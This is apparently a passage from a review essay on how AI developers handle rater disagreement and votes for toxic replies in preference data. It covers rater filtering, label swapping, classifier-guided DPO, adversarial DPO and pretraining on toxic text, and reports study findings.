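Disagreement is common in ordinary preference data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual judgments behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000 pairs, with three to five raters each). Raters disagreed about which reply was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, even after the researchers set aside pairs with only ties and slight preferences. Most disagreements came from matters of taste or unclear requests. Of the MultiPref disagreements they examined, 38% involved length and 5% involved a choice between complying and refusing. Rudeness was not one of their ten categories, so the study offers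 little evidence of how often raters split over tone.

Zhang and colleagues tried to identify the pairs that had divided raters by the size of the gap between an ordinary reward model's scores for the two replies. This worked slightly worse than chance, even for models trained on every individual vote. Their distributional model did better, scoring 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It predicted individual choices about as accurately as an ordinary model. A version of the earlier method from Siththaranjan and colleagues detected disagreement less well, and it predicted only 53% and 57% of choices correctly, compared with about 66% and 68% for the ordinary model. Distributional models can therefore flag some contested pairs for a person to read, but they are not yet reliable enough to sort them automatically.

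The simpler alternative is to delete contested pairs. The public release of HelpSteer2 leaves out samples with high disagreement. Deleting them avoids teaching a model one side of a dispute, but also removes examples that could teach it that the dispute exists.

### Dropping inconsistent raters

A developer might instead suspect that some votes for toxic replies are careless. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many ratings do not reflect a real preference, and that developers should check for this before deciding how to combine the ratings.

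The researchers looked for cases where one person scored very similar items at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They found 136 among 683 pairs in PRISM. They then sorted 44 of these cases, in which both the message and the reply were identical. They judged that 25 involved no real preference, as when someone scored a standard greeting 10, 50 and 100 at different times. In another 14, the rater seemed to form an opinion on the spot. One person gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it could seem either balanced or evasive. The researchers selected these 44 cases for their large gaps, and PRISM participants usually gave identical replies nearly identical scores.

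In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. The more consistent half of the raters gave ratings 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

Such a filter therefore reduces noise but also changes the values in the data, because raters who are more permissive about harm lose influence, even if their views are sincere. Part of the link between permissiveness and inconsistency may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing the same number of raters at random would also flip some verdicts, so the difference between consistent and inconsistent raters cannot account for the whole 18.6%.

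Developers could not easily screen out inconsistent raters in advance, because demographic, political and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether removing these raters improves a reward model. PluriHarms also covers harmful prompts, not rude replies. If the pattern held for rude replies, dropping inconsistent raters would reduce the number of votes for toxic replies, but nobody appears to have tested this.

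The filter could also misclassify a conditional preference as carelessness. Someone whose reaction to a jibe depends on its target would score two similar-looking replies very differently. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that variable judgments can still be useful. Someone who picks a reply in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a model can reasonably learn.

### Relabelling harmful choices

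Movva and colleagues found that Arena voters usually rejected refusals of toxic requests. They took up to 1,000 of the pairs with the strongest contrast between refusing and complying, and swapped the chosen and rejected answers. They then trained a small reward model on the altered data and tested it on RewardBench 2, a standard test of whether reward models pick the right reply.

Without the swaps, the model learned to prefer unsafe answers and picked the right reply on 8.9% of the safety questions, below the 25% expected from guessing. After 1,000 swaps, it scored 46.2%. Its results on the other parts of the test, including mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the original model's margin of error.

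This is the clearest evidence that a small number of identifiable votes can do a lot of damage, and that a developer can repair much of it with little effort. However, the repaired model still got more than half the safety questions wrong. The test also covered unsafe requests, so a model could improve on it without handling insults any better. And the swaps targeted refusals, which do not fully explain Arena voters' preference for sexual content.

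Swapping the labels on preference pairs is a stronger intervention than deleting the pairs. If 90 of 100 voters chose the unsafe answer to a request over a refusal, the fitted reward gap between the two is +2.20. Deleting those pairs leaves the model with no evidence about the request, while swapping them produces a gap of −2.20, as if 90 voters had preferred the refusal.

The same correction can change which chatbots seem best. When Movva and colleagues recalculated Arena's ratings with the swapped votes, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points, enough to raise its expected win rate against a previously equal opponent from 50% to about 66%. The new ratings may be a better guide to safety, but they no longer measure what visitors preferred.

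### Letting a rule or a classifier pick the winner

A developer can also avoid contested votes by deciding in advance which kind of reply should win. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, did this for the safety portion of a dataset used to train reward models. The prompts were already labelled as harmful or benign, and the replies as refusing or complying. They chose the refusal as the winner for harmful prompts and the compliant reply for benign ones.

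Liu and colleagues found that training on all the adversarial prompts, which disguise harmful requests or make harmless ones look suspicious, reduced the model's general ability more than it improved its safety on their validation data. So they kept only the adversarial pairs that an earlier version of the model had judged correctly. This improved safety scores with almost no loss of general ability, but they do not give figures for this step alone.

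On the public RewardBench test, the larger model averaged 93.8 when trained on the final selection of about 80,000 pairs and 92.6 when trained on all 378,000. Its safety scores were almost the same, at 92.0 and 91.9, and the smaller model's safety score fell from 91.5 with the full set to 90.6 with the selection. The higher averages therefore came mostly from other kinds of questions.

The rule doesn't account for tone, so a rude answer to a harmless question about abortion would beat a polite refusal, as it might in Arena. Keeping only the pairs a model already gets right also tends to exclude borderline cases, where people are most likely to disagree.

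A toxicity classifier can enforce a preference for civil replies directly. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) had Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training, write five replies to each of 10,000 toxic online comments. They labelled the least toxic reply as chosen and the most toxic as rejected. In one version, a text classifier scored the replies. Other versions used probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations instead of its text.

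The untrained model gave toxic replies to 23% of 100 new comments. After DPO, the rate was 11% with the text classifier and 14% or 15% with probes. That gap is only three or four replies, and the text classifier both labelled the training pairs and scored the results, which favors the text classifier method. Wehner and Fritz ran each version once and describe the results as noisy.

Fine-tuning the same model to imitate 10,000 toxic comments raised its toxicity rate from 22% to 38%. Adding a penalty from a probe lowered the rate only to 35%. Training on pairs of better and worse replies seems far more effective than imitation with a penalty, although the two experiments also used different training text.

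Training on the text classifier's choices also made toxicity harder to detect from the model's internal activations. New probes scored 0.77 afterwards, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, compared with 0.93 and 0.99 after training on probes' choices. A developer who wants to monitor a model's internals may therefore prefer probes, even if they remove slightly less toxicity.

Neither method measures whether the chosen reply was useful. The trained model would also learn the classifier's mistakes, such as treating words for social groups as signs of toxicity. Replacing the classifier with a language model would introduce other preferences. Zhang and colleagues examined pairs of replies that had divided human raters because one complied and the other refused. A language model picked the compliant reply 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time, whereas Pasch found that AI judges rated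 refusals more favourably than Arena's voters did. The choice of judge could therefore shift the data towards either compliance or refusal.

### Using toxic replies as examples of what to avoid

Toxic replies can be useful in training if they are always on the losing side. Kim and Lee (2024), in *Adversarial DPO*, first taught a Llama 2 model to produce toxic replies when its input contained a special marker. They used this mode to generate a toxic reply to each message, alongside two ordinary replies that another model labelled as chosen and rejected. Training then combined two comparisons:

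loss = −log σ( β · (chosen versus rejected) + γ · (chosen versus toxic) )

Here σ turns the total into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The first comparison is the same as in ordinary DPO. The second raises the probability of the chosen reply and lowers that of the toxic one, both measured against the model's own toxic mode. The weights β and γ were 0.3 and 0.2. Because the same model generates the toxic replies, it learns to avoid replies it might actually produce.

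GPT-4 graded the results on conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot and on ordinary friendly conversations. All three models below had the same initial fine-tuning.

| Training | Toxic, hostile conversations | Evasive, hostile conversations | Evasive, ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial fine-tuning only | 13.3% | 31.7% | 2.2% |
| Followed by ordinary DPO | 0.2% | 41.5% | 10.9% |
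| Followed by adversarial DPO | 1.2% | 33.9% | 2.7% |

Ordinary DPO removed slightly more toxicity than adversarial DPO but taught the model to be evasive, often by saying that it didn't know or didn't understand. On the 772 hostile conversations, adversarial DPO produced about eight more toxic replies and 59 fewer evasive ones. That makes it the better choice for a developer who worries about useless answers, unless a single toxic reply would do serious damage. Since raters also dislike refusals, a model that avoids insults by being evasive could perform badly in the next round of preference collection.

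Kim and Lee trained each model only once, and GPT-4's grades agreed only moderately well with human ones. Their method also leaves the model with a toxic mode that someone could trigger by accident or on purpose. Their results do not establish what raters want, because a language model chose the preferred replies.

### Choosing and cleaning the source

Developers can also try to keep toxic text out by choosing their training data sources. Churina and Jaidka (2024), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Noisy Data for Political Argument Generation and Post Guidance*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on political posts from either Reddit alone or Reddit and Twitter together. They had each version write arguments from lists of key phrases and scored the results with Perspective.

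The model trained only on Reddit wrote arguments that were more respectful than the mixed model's (an average score of 0.52 compared with 0.44) and more compassionate (0.53 compared with 0.43). But they were also slightly more toxic, averaging 0.21 compared with 0.18. A training source can therefore improve the quality of a discussion without making it less toxic. Reddit users also often agreed with offensive comments in the threads Baheti and colleagues studied, which is another reason not to treat Reddit as a clean source.

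Churina and Jaidka also removed posts that annotators had labelled uncivil from a copy of the mixed data, which cut it by about 6%. They conclude that cleaning by hand has limited potential. Their published comparison is a weak test of this, because the models were given instructions and sometimes a few examples, rather than fine-tuned on the cleaned posts. When the models were told to be respectful, average toxicity was about 0.07 whether or not the examples came from cleaned data, but the researchers found the resulting prose overly polite and robotic.

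Removing all toxic text can backfire, at least in pretraining, when a model learns to predict huge amounts of text before any preference training. For *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. Each version saw the same amount of clean web text plus a different amount of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. The table gives the average toxicity of replies to one set of test prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

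| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Steering means shifting a model's internal activations away from toxicity as it generates text. The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic at first but easier to correct. Li and colleagues argue that a model trained on more examples of toxicity forms a clearer internal concept of it, which later training can suppress with little effect on anything else. Probes detected toxicity more accurately in a model trained with 4chan data than in one trained without it, which supports their argument. Steering helped less when 4chan text made up more than 10% of the training data, and strong steering reduced the 4chan model's general ability to predict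 text more than it did for the model trained without 4chan data.

These results do not justify leaving toxic replies as winners in preference data, because preference labels teach a model whether to produce toxic text, whereas pretraining teaches it what such text looks like. They fit better with adversarial DPO, which uses toxic replies only as examples to avoid.

### Whether filtering overrides what raters want

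Critics of filtering can object that preference data is supposed to record what people want, so a developer who deletes or reverses votes for toxic replies is imposing their own taste. This would matter most in controversial conversations, where people can disagree about whether a reply is plain-spoken or insulting.

Filters also remove the wrong text. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) warns that cleaning rules, such as lists of slurs or minimum popularity scores, may not match the intention behind them and can bias a model. In one printed example of incivility from the posts that Churina and Jaidka used, a Reddit user explains that their opinion reflects their experience as a Black American. The excerpt contains no insult, although the rest of the post might. Perspective's sensitivity to dialect creates a similar risk. A filter that removed such text would teach a model that some people's ordinary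 speech is unacceptable.

Filtering could also remove answers that people value for good reasons. In PRISM, Movva and colleagues found that giving substantive information in answer to a question about abortion raised a reply's win rate by 11 percentage points. If a classifier marks such answers as toxic because of their vocabulary, filtering would favor the evasive replies that participants disliked.

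The main reply to the objection is that a rater who votes for the better of two poor answers is not endorsing its tone. The low scores for toxic replies in PRISM would fit this explanation. If raters only tolerated the rudeness, a developer who removes it and keeps the information gives them something closer to what they wanted.

Even if a rater's vote for a toxic answer over a refusal is weak evidence that they liked its tone, swapping the labels is wrong because it records that they preferred the refusal. Deleting the pair is more faithful to the rater, but loses the evidence that the answer was useful. It would be better to rewrite the toxic answer politely and ask the same raters to compare the two versions. If they prefer the polite one, a model can be trained on it without overriding their preferences.

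The reply also fails when people do want the content. Some Arena voters seem to want sexual material, and better alternatives would not change that. A developer may still have good reasons not to provide it, such as children using the product. That is a decision about what the product should do, and it would be inaccurate to justify it by calling the votes noise.

Personalised models could avoid some of these conflicts by giving each group what it prefers. In the parking example, the two groups would get reward gaps of +1.39 and −0.85 instead of a compromise. Movva and colleagues propose personalising only low-risk features. In Community Alignment, a dataset that records who made each choice, they estimated that 18% of raters preferred paragraphs to lists, against the general trend. Learning this preference from 16 conversations per person improved predictions of their choices by about one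 percentage point on a standard measure. They advise more caution with political and moral preferences, because personalising these could create echo chambers. The same caution probably applies to rudeness, given the feedback loops that Kyrychenko and colleagues fear.

### What fuller records would preserve

Much of the dispute arises because raters have to express several judgments through a single choice. Developers could record more of those judgments when they collect the data.

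Scores would show whether a winning reply was good or only less bad than the others. *HRLAIF* (2024), a study of training with AI feedback, had evaluators record both which reply they preferred and how satisfied they were. It notes that a higher win rate does not necessarily mean a better model. With scores, a developer could exclude toxic replies that won with 35 points and look more closely at those that won with 95.

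Raters with extreme reactions have the most influence on an average score, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Asking raters to choose between replies limits any one person's influence. Recording both scores and choices would let a developer see when they favour different replies.

Labelling tone and content separately would let developers reward one without the other. Suppose the useful arithmetic in the sharp parking reply adds 1.2 to its reward and the jibe subtracts 0.4. The reply then leads by 0.8 and wins 69% of the time, and an ordinary reward model rewards the reply as a whole, including the jibe. With separate labels, a developer could work out that the same arithmetic without the jibe should win about 77% of the time, even if no rater ever saw such a reply.

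Meta used a related method for *Llama 2* (2023). Its annotators compared replies for helpfulness and for safety under different guidelines, and added a safety label when comparing for safety. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* proposes asking people which features they care about as well as which example they prefer. But raters may not be able to judge tone and content independently. In a study by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers missed more factual errors when a text sounded assertive, so a rude but confident reply might be rated more accurate than it is. The labels also cannot separate tone from content if every useful reply in the data is rude and every polite one lacks substance.

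Developers need the user's message to interpret a toxic reply, because it shows whether the user asked for an insult or was hostile first. Most datasets contain the message, but filters that score only the reply ignore it. A developer who considered both could remove unprovoked insults, keep requested jokes, and train the model to stay civil when a user is hostile.

Movva and colleagues found that including the user's message did not improve their predictions of which reply people would choose, perhaps because a reply usually reveals what the user asked. But that result averages over all kinds of conversation, and provoked insults are so rare that the message could matter a great deal in those cases without changing the average.

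Giving each rater an anonymous ID would let researchers find groups like the two in the parking example, and repeating a few questions would show how stable each person's choices are. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that checking every judgment would be expensive, but argue that even a small set of repeated questions can be informative. No one yet knows how few repeats would be enough to noticeably improve the data.
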